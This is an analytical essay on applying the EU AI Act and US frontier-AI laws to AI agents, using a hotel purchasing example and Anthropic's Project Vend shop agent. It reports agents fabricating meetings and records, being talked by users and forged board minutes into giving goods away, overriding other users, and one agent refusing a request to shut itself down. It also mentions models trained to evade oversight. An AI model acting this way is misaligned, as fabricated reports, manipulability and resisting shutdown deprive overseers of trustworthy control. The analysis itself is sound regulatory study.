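# Applying Frontier AI Regulation to AI Agents and Multi-Agent Systems

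## AI agents and the laws written for models and products

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with limited human supervision, using tools and acting on its surroundings. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, process invoices and do research. Frontier AI regulation is the body of law on the most capable AI models and the companies that develop them. The main examples are the European Union's AI Act, which also covers ordinary AI products, and two US state laws, one in California and one in New York. Legislators wrote the EU's Act before agents came into wide use, and it does not define "agent", as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. Applying such laws to agents therefore means working out which part of an agent each duty applies to.

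### How a model becomes an agent

Every agent of this kind contains a model, which is a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, and the model uses them to turn an input into an output, usually text. On its own, a language model produces text and stops. It cannot open a web page or send a payment. Scaffolding is the software around the model that turns it into an agent. It includes the tools, the stored memory, the standing instructions (prompts) and the control loop that runs the model repeatedly.

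For example, a hotel manager might ask a purchasing agent to buy 400 new bath towels for under €6,000 by March 1. The scaffolding sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a supplier search, an email account and an order form. The model produces a plan and a tool request, in a fixed format, to run the supplier search. The scaffolding runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. With the prices now in its input, the model produces the next tool request, perhaps to email two suppliers asking for a bulk discount. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool request, or until the scaffolding hits a limit on time or money.

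In their compliance guide for companies that supply agents, Nannini and colleagues divide an agent's activity into five functions: breaking a goal into sub-tasks, calling outside tools, carrying out intermediate steps without approval for each, changing something in the outside world, and adjusting the plan to the results. They treat tool calls as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

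An agent's tools can also limit what it does. If the manager writes the €6,000 limit only into the prompt, the model may still produce an order for €7,000, but a payment tool that rejects anything above €6,000 will block that order whatever the model produces. Two agents with the same model can therefore carry very different risks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the EU Act, argues that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once the model is used in a particular architecture, with particular tools and in a particular setting.

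### One model, many instances

An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task, memory and permissions. A subagent is an agent instance that another agent starts and directs. Suppose the hotel's purchasing agent starts one subagent to collect quotes, another to check suppliers' delivery records, and a third to place and track the order. Four instances are now running, and their permissions can differ. For example, only the ordering subagent might be able to use the payment tool.

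Suppose also that 200 hotels use the same product in the same way.

| Level | In the example | Who controls it | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights that produce the text | The AI company that trained them | 1 |
| System | The purchasing product: the model plus its scaffolding | The software vendor | 1 |
| Deployment | The product as one hotel sets it up, with its accounts and budget | That hotel | 200 |
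| Agent instance | One running copy with its own task | Whoever started it: a manager or another agent | 800 |

An hour later all 800 instances may be gone, while everything above them in the table remains. A mistake can begin at any level. The model may tend to invent delivery dates, the vendor may ship a careless default, the hotel may grant too large a budget, or a subagent may misread a quote. EU law already separates some of these levels. Nannini and colleagues explain that when a vendor's agent runs on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the system separately, and different companies may be responsible for each.

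Several agents that communicate or act on one another form a multi-agent system, whether one company controls them all or several do. The hotel's four instances form such a system. If the subagent that collects quotes writes to a supplier that also uses an agent for sales, the system spans two companies.

### Where agents strain the older rules

Much AI regulation fits systems like a credit-scoring model, which produces a number that a loan officer uses to grant or refuse a loan. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the underlying assumption as one of static artifacts whose effects always pass through a human user. Agents break this assumption. The hotel manager approves the goal and perhaps the final order, but not the forty steps in between. How much approval an agent needs is a setting, which Nannini and colleagues describe as ranging from confirmation of every action to none. The same product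 can therefore work under close supervision in one hotel and almost none in another.

Agents can also run indefinitely across many sessions, as Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes. Such an agent is idle most of the time. When an event such as a scheduled task or a signal from another program starts it, it works, saves information about what happened and goes idle again. Its memory and permissions carry over between sessions and can outlast the reasons for them. Suppose the hotel's agent stored a note in January that a supplier delivers on time, and still has the payment login in June. It may reorder from that supplier after a change of ownership, though nobody at the hotel has given it an instruction for months. Any safety assessment the vendor made in January covered the software without that note.

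Coordination is the third source of strain. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and results. The hotel's agent uses its subagents this way. Agents struggle when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba in four simulated settings where several users' agents had to share something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. Because the users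 were also simulated, the experiments don't show how often real colleagues would have these problems. Designating a leader and stating priorities clearly helped when agents shared a computing budget. For food orders, it helped to block agents from ordering until they had read their messages. These fixes matter to regulators because they change the arrangement between agents, which may not belong to any single vendor or model developer.

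### How long and how widely agents work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an AI can finish. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this "time horizon" as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50 percent probability. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main figures from the news site The Information: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The agent may need much less time than the person. On work that calls for judgment and has no checkable answer, the models still fell short of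 people.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on research tasks their own staff give to AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The gap is not surprising, because real research is messier than a benchmark. It matters less for the law than for forecasting, since an agent that fails at a task may already have sent emails and placed orders.

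The use of AI agents is spreading mostly among large firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that, in the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, 40 percent of respondents from organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 percent. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cautions that the survey collects 1,719 respondents' accounts of their own organizations and is not a count of firms. *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* (Virani, 2026) describes a single project in which, on September 1, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and had an answer 88 hours later.

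### Model, product, developer

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It sorts AI products into risk tiers by intended use and sets separate duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that put such products or models on the EU market.

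California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires developers of frontier models to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also places safety duties on large developers.

Between them these laws attach duties to the trained model, to the product and its intended use, and to the developer as a company.

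A duty attached to a model stays with its weights, whatever anyone later builds with them. Regulators cannot examine every model closely, so they usually pick out the ones that matter by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold takes on extra duties. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, perform roughly 10^25 operations, which is the threshold in the EU AI Act. The Act treats a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk if it exceeds that threshold or if the European Commission designates it individually.

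Compute is useful as a filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But the link between compute and capability has weakened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations. A law with a threshold of 10^26, such as California's, will miss such models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls the news very bad for proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute. A reply notes that the statement covers most of the year's models, not all, so the largest may still exceed the threshold.

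Agents add a different kind of difficulty because the compute count covers only training. It does not change when a vendor adds a payment tool or a year of memory, or when a company starts 10,000 copies. Replacing compute with a more direct measure would not solve this. Kaplan considers pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based partly on it. Loss also describes only the model, and it leaves out the later training stage that teaches a model to write code and follow instructions.

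Product rules classify a system by its intended use. Nannini and colleagues observe that the vast majority of agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools, yet the EU's duties differ sharply among them. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, the Act's category for products under its heaviest safety duties, while one that answers customers' questions and issues refunds normally is not. The hotel's towel buyer would very likely fall outside the category too, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) estimates that most agents probably fall outside the Act's list of high-risk uses. Classifying by intended use works well for software with one settled job, but much of an agent's job depends on what the manager types. If the agent can read the hotel's email, the manager could have it sorting job applications next week.

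Duties on the developer cover what a company publishes, how it assesses dangers and what it reports when something goes wrong. They can apply without anyone first deciding which product was at fault. But they bind only the few companies that train frontier models, so they would not cover the hotel or an ordinary software vendor. They also do not clearly link the company to the running copies of its model. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) notes that California's law addresses models that might evade human control, but does not specify how to attribute the evasion when a system spans millions of instances, starts subagents or shares its weights with other deployments.

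These duties also take effect at different times. A compute threshold applies when a developer trains a model, and product rules apply when a vendor sells the product or a customer puts it to use. A company's reporting duty may begin only after an incident. The hotel's ordering subagent starts long after the training and the sale, runs for ten minutes and stops. If it pays for the towels twice, does any duty on the model, the product or the developer cover the subagent, and when does that duty apply?

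## How the EU AI Act classifies an agent

The EU AI Act treats the hotel's ordering subagent as part of an AI system, the vendor's purchasing product, and gives it no legal status of its own. The subagent depends on a general-purpose AI model that another company trained. The Act places duties on the vendor and the model's developer, and can place some on the hotel. How heavy these duties are depends mainly on the vendor's stated purpose for the product, and much less on how the agent works.

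### The system and the model inside it

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues found that agents satisfy every element of this definition. The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers both agents that wait for approval before every action and agents that never wait. Adaptiveness includes the memory an agent accumulates, such as the hotel agent's note about a reliable supplier. An agent also influences its environment more clearly than a chatbot does, since it can place an order.

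The large language models that drive current agents also easily meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63), which depends on whether a model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The agent itself counts as a system, not a model.

The Act also defines a general-purpose AI system as a product that runs on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes. An assistant that books flights, edits spreadsheets and answers email qualifies, but an agent that only handles refunds does not, even if its model can do other tasks.

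In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for the Act, the European Commission says that agents are not a separate category and that the definitions of AI system and general-purpose AI model are enough to cover them. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model, and it will usually count as a system because it has some form of interface. The Commission also points to rules that apply to agents whatever their risk category, such as the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. It calls its thinking "only preliminary" and leaves open whether agents will need their own strategy.

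On April 16, 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, put the emphasis slightly differently. She said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, and that its transparency rules for generative AI also apply (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). The AI Office was still assessing the new risks. The Act attaches few duties to general-purpose AI systems as such, so most of what an agent's vendor must do still depends on whether the system is high-risk.

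In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It added the term "Agentic AI", without defining it, to a list of codes for the organizations that certify high-risk systems. The code with that term covers emerging technologies that no other code covers, but a neighboring code already covers systems that run on general-purpose models. A certifier could reasonably put an ordinary language-model agent under either code.

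### High risk by intended purpose

Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases, and high-risk systems must meet requirements that include risk management and human oversight. The first case comes from product safety law. It covers a system that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product, if EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second case covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, but its provider must document that assessment and register the system. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

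Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as shown in the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. A vendor can accurately describe a general-purpose agent without mentioning hiring, loans or exams, though customers may use it for all three. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it was unsettled whether a provider could avoid the high-risk category just by describing other uses, or whether authorities could consider how people actually used the agent.

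The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19, treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. The system's intended purpose then includes those uses, especially where its capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not exclude a use that the provider's examples or marketing promote. The provider must describe any limits clearly and coherently across all its materials.

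Under this rule, a vendor that advertises "an agent for any office task" and never mentions hiring would have a high-risk product. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the rule as much-needed clarity. It gives vendors a reason to state exclusions, but it concerns only how a provider describes a product. It does not require the agent to refuse when a customer asks it to rank applicants. A vendor that writes the right exclusions everywhere could sell much the same software as one that doesn't, with far lighter duties.

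Keeping a person in the loop does not change the classification either. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary of the drafts, explains that human involvement cannot alter the purpose and area a provider intends for a system. Human oversight is one of the requirements a high-risk system must meet. How often an agent stops for approval, the setting that varies most among agents, therefore has no effect on its risk category.

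The guidelines are unfinished and not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation deadline from June 23 to July 23 and promised a final text by the end of 2026. No final version appears to have been published by early December, and the Commission's page for the guidelines offers only the drafts.

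Classification was difficult even for conventional software. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business, tried to classify 106 corporate AI systems, from purchasing to human resources, for its study *AI Act* (2023), using drafts of the law then under negotiation. It judged 19 to be high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited, but could not classify the other 42, nearly 40 percent. In employment, for example, it could not tell where recommending work to someone ended and allocating a "task" began.

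*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a newer study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, applies the final Act and finds less uncertainty. Researchers used a language model and legal reviewers to classify 2,451 uses of AI at 628 German startups, and gave each startup the category of its riskiest use. They could not classify 69 startups, or 11 percent. About a quarter of the rest were high-risk, whereas the Commission had predicted in 2021 that only 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be.

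The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the earlier study counted individual systems and the later one counted companies. Neither study looked specifically at agents, but the later one attributes the unresolved cases to missing details and to products whose category depends on how customers deploy them. The category of a general-purpose agent normally depends on deployment in the same way.

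### When a customer becomes a provider

A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. In the towel example, the AI company is the provider of the model, the software vendor is the provider of the system and the hotel is the deployer. Providers have most of the obligations, including assessing a high-risk system before supplying it. A deployer of a high-risk system mainly has to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign someone to oversee it.

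Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The change of purpose matters most for agents, because a customer can make it without changing any code.

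A hotel manager might forward 60 job applications to the purchasing agent and ask for the best five. If this changes the system's intended purpose, the hotel becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system and must have it assessed, as a software company would. If it does not, the hotel is using a low-risk purchasing product in an unusual way, and nobody has any high-risk duties. Article 25 fits a hotel that adopts the agent as its regular recruitment tool much better than a manager who does this once. It is unclear where the line falls between these cases. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

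The Digital Omnibus changed the rules that apply after such a switch. The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate with the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

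This exception and the draft guidelines both give vendors a reason to exclude hiring consistently in all their materials. Doing so can keep a vendor's agent out of the high-risk category and free the vendor from having to help a customer who uses it for hiring anyway. That customer then has the provider's duties without the vendor's documents. This leaves the most technical duties with the party least able to carry them out, though the policy makes some sense, since a vendor should not have to support a use it ruled out.

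### Supervisors and dates

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 75(1), as the Omnibus amended it, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system, such as an agent, if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its model. It also supervises AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise systems in some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, regulated products and the administration of justice, as well as deployers outside the provider's group. This arrangement has applied since August 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* by Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital laws.

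Article 75a lets the AI Office demand information about these systems and access to them, order companies to retain data, and inspect premises. Under Article 75c, the Office can also fine a company and add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that would be up to about €1.4 million a day. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months.

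The Act's duties start on different dates. The table is based on the amended Act and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply | An agent it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation | A sales agent that exploits a customer's disability and causes serious harm |
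| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | Any agent, through the company that trained its model |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties and most remaining rules | A booking agent that chats with hotel guests |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | An image-editing agent without adequate safeguards |
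| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for uses on the Annex III list | An agent that screens job applicants |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products | An agent that serves as a safety component in a medical device |

Legislators postponed the Annex III duties, originally set for August 2026, partly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. Parliament's researchers found that standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management, by October 2026.

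Article 111(2) gives further relief to high-risk systems already on the market. A system that a provider first sold before the relevant date needs to comply only after a significant change to its design, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The sale date of the first unit of a type and model determines whether the exemption applies, so later copies benefit too. It is unclear how long the exemption would last for agents, because vendors often replace the model inside an agent. If that counts as a significant design change, many agents will soon lose the exemption.

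### Three agents classified

Suppose a vendor's agent, which runs on another company's model, reads job applications, ranks the candidates and emails the ones it rejects. A supermarket chain uses it to hire cashiers. The agent is high-risk because Annex III lists the analysis and filtering of job applications, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview names CV-sorting software as an example. It does not qualify for the exception for systems without significant risk, because ranking candidates in this way involves profiling them. It would still be high-risk if a recruiter approved every rejection.

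The vendor is the provider, the supermarket chain is the deployer, and a national authority supervises both. The company that supplies the model must agree in writing with the vendor on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. The high-risk duties begin on December 2, 2027. Until then, rejected applicants depend mostly on other law, especially the limits on automated decisions in the EU's data protection rules. If the agent chats with candidates, the vendor must already design it so that they know they are dealing with AI.

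The second case is a general assistant that a model developer sells under its own name. It can browse the web, send email and operate other software. The developer is the provider of both the model and the system, so it has both sets of duties. If the model is classified as having systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk. The transparency rules already apply to the assistant.

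Whether the assistant is high-risk depends on how the developer presents it. Under the draft guidelines, it is high-risk if the developer's website shows a manager using it to shortlist candidates, even if the terms of service forbid employment decisions. It is probably not high-risk if the developer clearly excludes every Annex III use in all its materials and shows none of them in its marketing. Either way, the AI Office supervises the developer, while a company that buys the assistant remains under national supervision. If that company uses the assistant for hiring despite the exclusion, it becomes a provider itself, probably also under a national authority.

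A private person might run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a home computer to sort family email, book train tickets and message tradespeople. Two exclusions in Article 2 are relevant here, and the Omnibus changed neither. Article 2(10) exempts people who use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional activity from the duties of deployers, and the definition of a deployer also excludes them. The person therefore has no duties as a deployer, even if the agent sends an embarrassing message to strangers.

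Article 2(12) concerns the people who publish the software. It excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licenses from the Act, unless someone supplies them as high-risk systems or they fall under the bans or the transparency rules. An agent that messages people directly may well fall under the transparency rules, and its publishers, if they count as providers, would then have to make sure that the people it contacts know they are dealing with AI. If the agent uses a commercial model, neither exclusion removes any of the duties that the company behind the model has for it.

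The draft guidelines could considerably narrow the open-source exclusion in Article 2(12). Publishers of open-source agents often invite people, in the documentation, to use them for anything. If that makes high-risk uses part of the intended purpose, the agent is high-risk and the exclusion no longer applies. From December 2027, a group of volunteers could then have the same duties as a company selling recruitment software, while a person running the agent at home would still have none. Whether the volunteers count as providers would depend partly on whether they supply the agent in the course of a commercial activity, which is often unclear for a free project.

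A home user can also lose the exclusion for personal use. Someone who runs a cleaning business from the same computer and has the agent rank job applicants is acting professionally, and is therefore at least a deployer. If the agent was not high-risk before, that person may also become its provider.

### Intended purpose when the agent chooses the steps

One objection to this scheme is that an intended purpose fixed before a sale cannot describe software that decides afterwards what to do. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act assumes that AI is a static artifact and that the people involved have distinct roles, and that both assumptions become brittle when a system acts and adapts on its own.

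Nannini and colleagues reply that the lack of a category for agents is deliberate. Legislators regulated systems by function rather than by architecture so that they would not have to revise the definitions whenever the technology changed. An agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect.

This reply is convincing for agents with a fixed job. The hotel's agent may email a supplier, read reviews or wait for a sale, but it is still buying towels. The Act has never required a provider to list the steps a system takes. The Commission also reviews the list of high-risk uses in Annex III every year and can add to it without redefining AI.

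The history of the Act weakens the claim that neutral definitions are enough. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added one during the negotiations. They evidently concluded that rules about uses did not adequately cover models with no particular use. A general-purpose agent raises the same difficulty, because it is a product with no particular use.

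The objection is strongest where the agent chooses a listed use as a means to another goal. Suppose the hotel manager tells a general-purpose agent to have the front desk fully staffed for July on a budget of €40,000. The agent advertises the jobs, collects applications, ranks them and invites five people to interviews. It has filtered job applicants, though the manager never asked for a ranking and the vendor may have excluded hiring in all its materials. Article 25 makes someone the provider for changing a system's purpose, and here neither the manager nor the vendor clearly did. An authority could argue that the manager's goal made selecting staff inevitable, which would put the duty on the hotel. That argument would be much weaker for a vaguer goal, such as cutting the cost of the front desk. Adding uses to Annex III would not help, because hiring is already on the list. The Commission's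 planned guidelines on Article 25 could close this gap by stating who is responsible for a purpose the agent chose.

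## A shop-running agent measured against the EU's product duties

In spring 2025, Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month with little supervision. *Project Vend*, a report Anthropic published that June, describes in detail what the agent did. The EU AI Act would have imposed almost no duties on the shop. The agent's mistakes would matter far more in a product that does have such duties, such as the supermarket chain's recruitment agent.

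### The shop in Anthropic's office

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run, supplied the physical labor. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was one long-running instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Under its prompt, it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, send email, change prices and chat with customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could also write notes, because the shop's full history would not fit into the model's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

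Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful goods, but it ran the business badly. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It bought a large batch of tungsten and other metal cubes and sold them below cost. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Employees also talked it into handing out discount codes. When one of them questioned this, it announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

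On March 31, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it tried to email Anthropic's security team, and its notes then recorded a meeting with that team that never happened. Anthropic could not determine what triggered the episode.

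Anthropic published a second *Project Vend* report in December 2025. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It had a customer database and a web browser, and it could see what each item had cost, but it had no way to pay, so a person had to check every purchase. Anthropic also gave it a supervisor, an agent called Seymour Cash that acted as chief executive. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and discounts fell by about 80 percent. Anthropic doubts that the supervisor contributed much to these improvements. Seymour Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it ran on the same model as Claudius, with many of the same blind spots. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before replying helped more.

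Anthropic then let outsiders try both versions. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* described the three-week trial in her newsroom in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The first version, which ran on the older model, kept to its rules while only a few colleagues could message it. Then the newsroom opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One of them invented a company rule against charging, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave them away, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute these losses to the improved system, but in Stern's account they came before the newer model and the supervisor were introduced.

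The second version held out for a while. Then a reporter produced forged board minutes suspending Seymour Cash's powers. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because its context window had filled up.

In its *Safety Report August 2025*, Andon Labs (2025) wrote that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted by June 2026 that people could run a vending machine much better. By then, Andon Labs had moved on to shops and cafés, where agents also hire and manage people.

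### Snacks are outside the high-risk rules, hiring is not

Selling snacks is not on the Annex III list of high-risk uses, and a vending agent is not a safety component of a regulated product. Its provider would therefore have none of the duties in Articles 9 to 15, however badly the agent ran the shop. The developer of the model would still have its own duties, and the transparency rules would require a design that lets customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that claims to own a blazer could conflict with that rule, because the claim suggests it is human. Otherwise contract law would cover the losses, which seems reasonable when the worst outcome is giving away a games console.

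The line is harder to apply when the agent moves into a listed use on its own. After a report of shoplifting during the second phase, Claudius asked an employee to become its security officer and began negotiating a wage of $10 an hour, below California's minimum. Nobody had intended it to recruit, and it backed down when another employee told it that it had no authority to hire.

Andon Labs' later agents recruit staff deliberately. One of them, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages a café in Stockholm, inside the EU. Brooks (2026) reports in *The barista is human* that it advertised for staff and oversees hiring. If such an agent enters service after the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, it will very likely be a high-risk system. Andon Labs would be both provider and deployer, because a company that builds a high-risk system for its own use counts as the system's provider.

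Suppose the supermarket chain's recruitment agent has Claudius's weaknesses, answers applicants' questions in a chat, and keeps notes on what the recruiters prefer. Could its vendor lawfully sell it in the EU after that date?

### Foreseeing and recording

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them, test the system against thresholds set in advance and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

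Job applicants have a stronger motive to manipulate an agent than journalists who want free snacks. A vendor can foresee that some will try, and can measure how often they succeed, even if Gardhouse and colleagues are right that Anthropic's researchers could not have anticipated the creative methods their colleagues used. Suppose 5,000 people apply, one in ten tries to manipulate the agent, and 2 percent of the attempts succeed. Ten people advance unfairly, and the vendor must decide whether that is acceptable.

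This estimate fails if one success changes how the agent treats everyone, as the invented rule did in the newsroom. The vendor would have to prevent applicants' messages from altering the ranking criteria or the shared notes, and could then probably comply with Article 9. The Article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so Gardhouse and colleagues expect it to miss harms that emerge from interactions nobody foresaw. But the risk management process is continuous, so a harm that appears in the first month becomes a known risk in the second.

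The logging duty is easier to meet. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that the provider and deployer can monitor it and spot risks and substantial modifications. The scaffolding already carries out every tool call, so it can store each call along with the text the model received.

The agent's own notes cannot serve as this log. Claudius recorded a meeting that never happened. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, which journalists at *Fortune* tested in 2026, recorded purchases it had not made. Even a perfect log would show only that the agent ranked one cashier above another, not why. Gardhouse and colleagues point to research in which models' explanations did not necessarily match the reasoning behind their behavior. The vendor can still comply with Article 12, which covers events rather than reasons. But the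 missing reasons become a problem when a rejected applicant uses the Act's separate right to an explanation from the supermarket.

### Human oversight and the stop button

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

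Sending the agent a message is an unreliable way to stop it. When a *Fortune* employee asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, it refused. That may have been the right response to someone without authority, but Seymour Cash accepted a forged order. The stop control belongs in the scaffolding, which can end the loop, cancel the agent's access to email and stop any subagents regardless of the model's output. This is not difficult to build, but a safe state is harder to define. If a recruiter stops the agent after it has sent 35 of 60 rejections, the remaining 25 are not sent, but someone must still use the log to find the 35 applicants who were rejected and write to them again.

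An output is much easier to reverse before it takes effect. Anthropic's second setup applied this to purchases by letting the agent choose goods but not pay for them. The recruitment agent could likewise draft rejections for a recruiter to send. But a recruiter who approves 60 drafts in five minutes averages five seconds on each, and Article 14 requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

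Approval also misses what an agent fails to do. An agent called Luna manages Andon Labs' San Francisco shop. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it and did nothing while an employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. After Andon Labs' staff told it to search its memory for its own rules and reassess the employee, Luna recommended dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out. Their review protected the employee from a hasty decision, but no approval step would have revealed that the policy had lapsed. Similarly, a recruiter who checks every rejection will not notice an application that the agent never read.

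Nannini and colleagues add that reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, may produce models that evade oversight. The vendor can satisfy Article 14 if people take the consequential steps and also look for missing ones, but the agent then loses some of the independence for which customers buy it. This is why Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

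### Accuracy without a right answer

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy measures in the instructions for use.

Accuracy can only be measured where there is a right answer. There is one to whether an applicant holds a food hygiene certificate, but not to who would make the best cashier. Gardhouse and colleagues make the same point about an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where officials must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. The vendor could publish how often the agent's ranking agrees with that of experienced recruiters, but this measures how closely the agent matches the recruiters, including their prejudices. Consistency is easier to test, for example by submitting the same application in January and June.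 An agent that abandons a discount policy within days would probably fail a consistency test.

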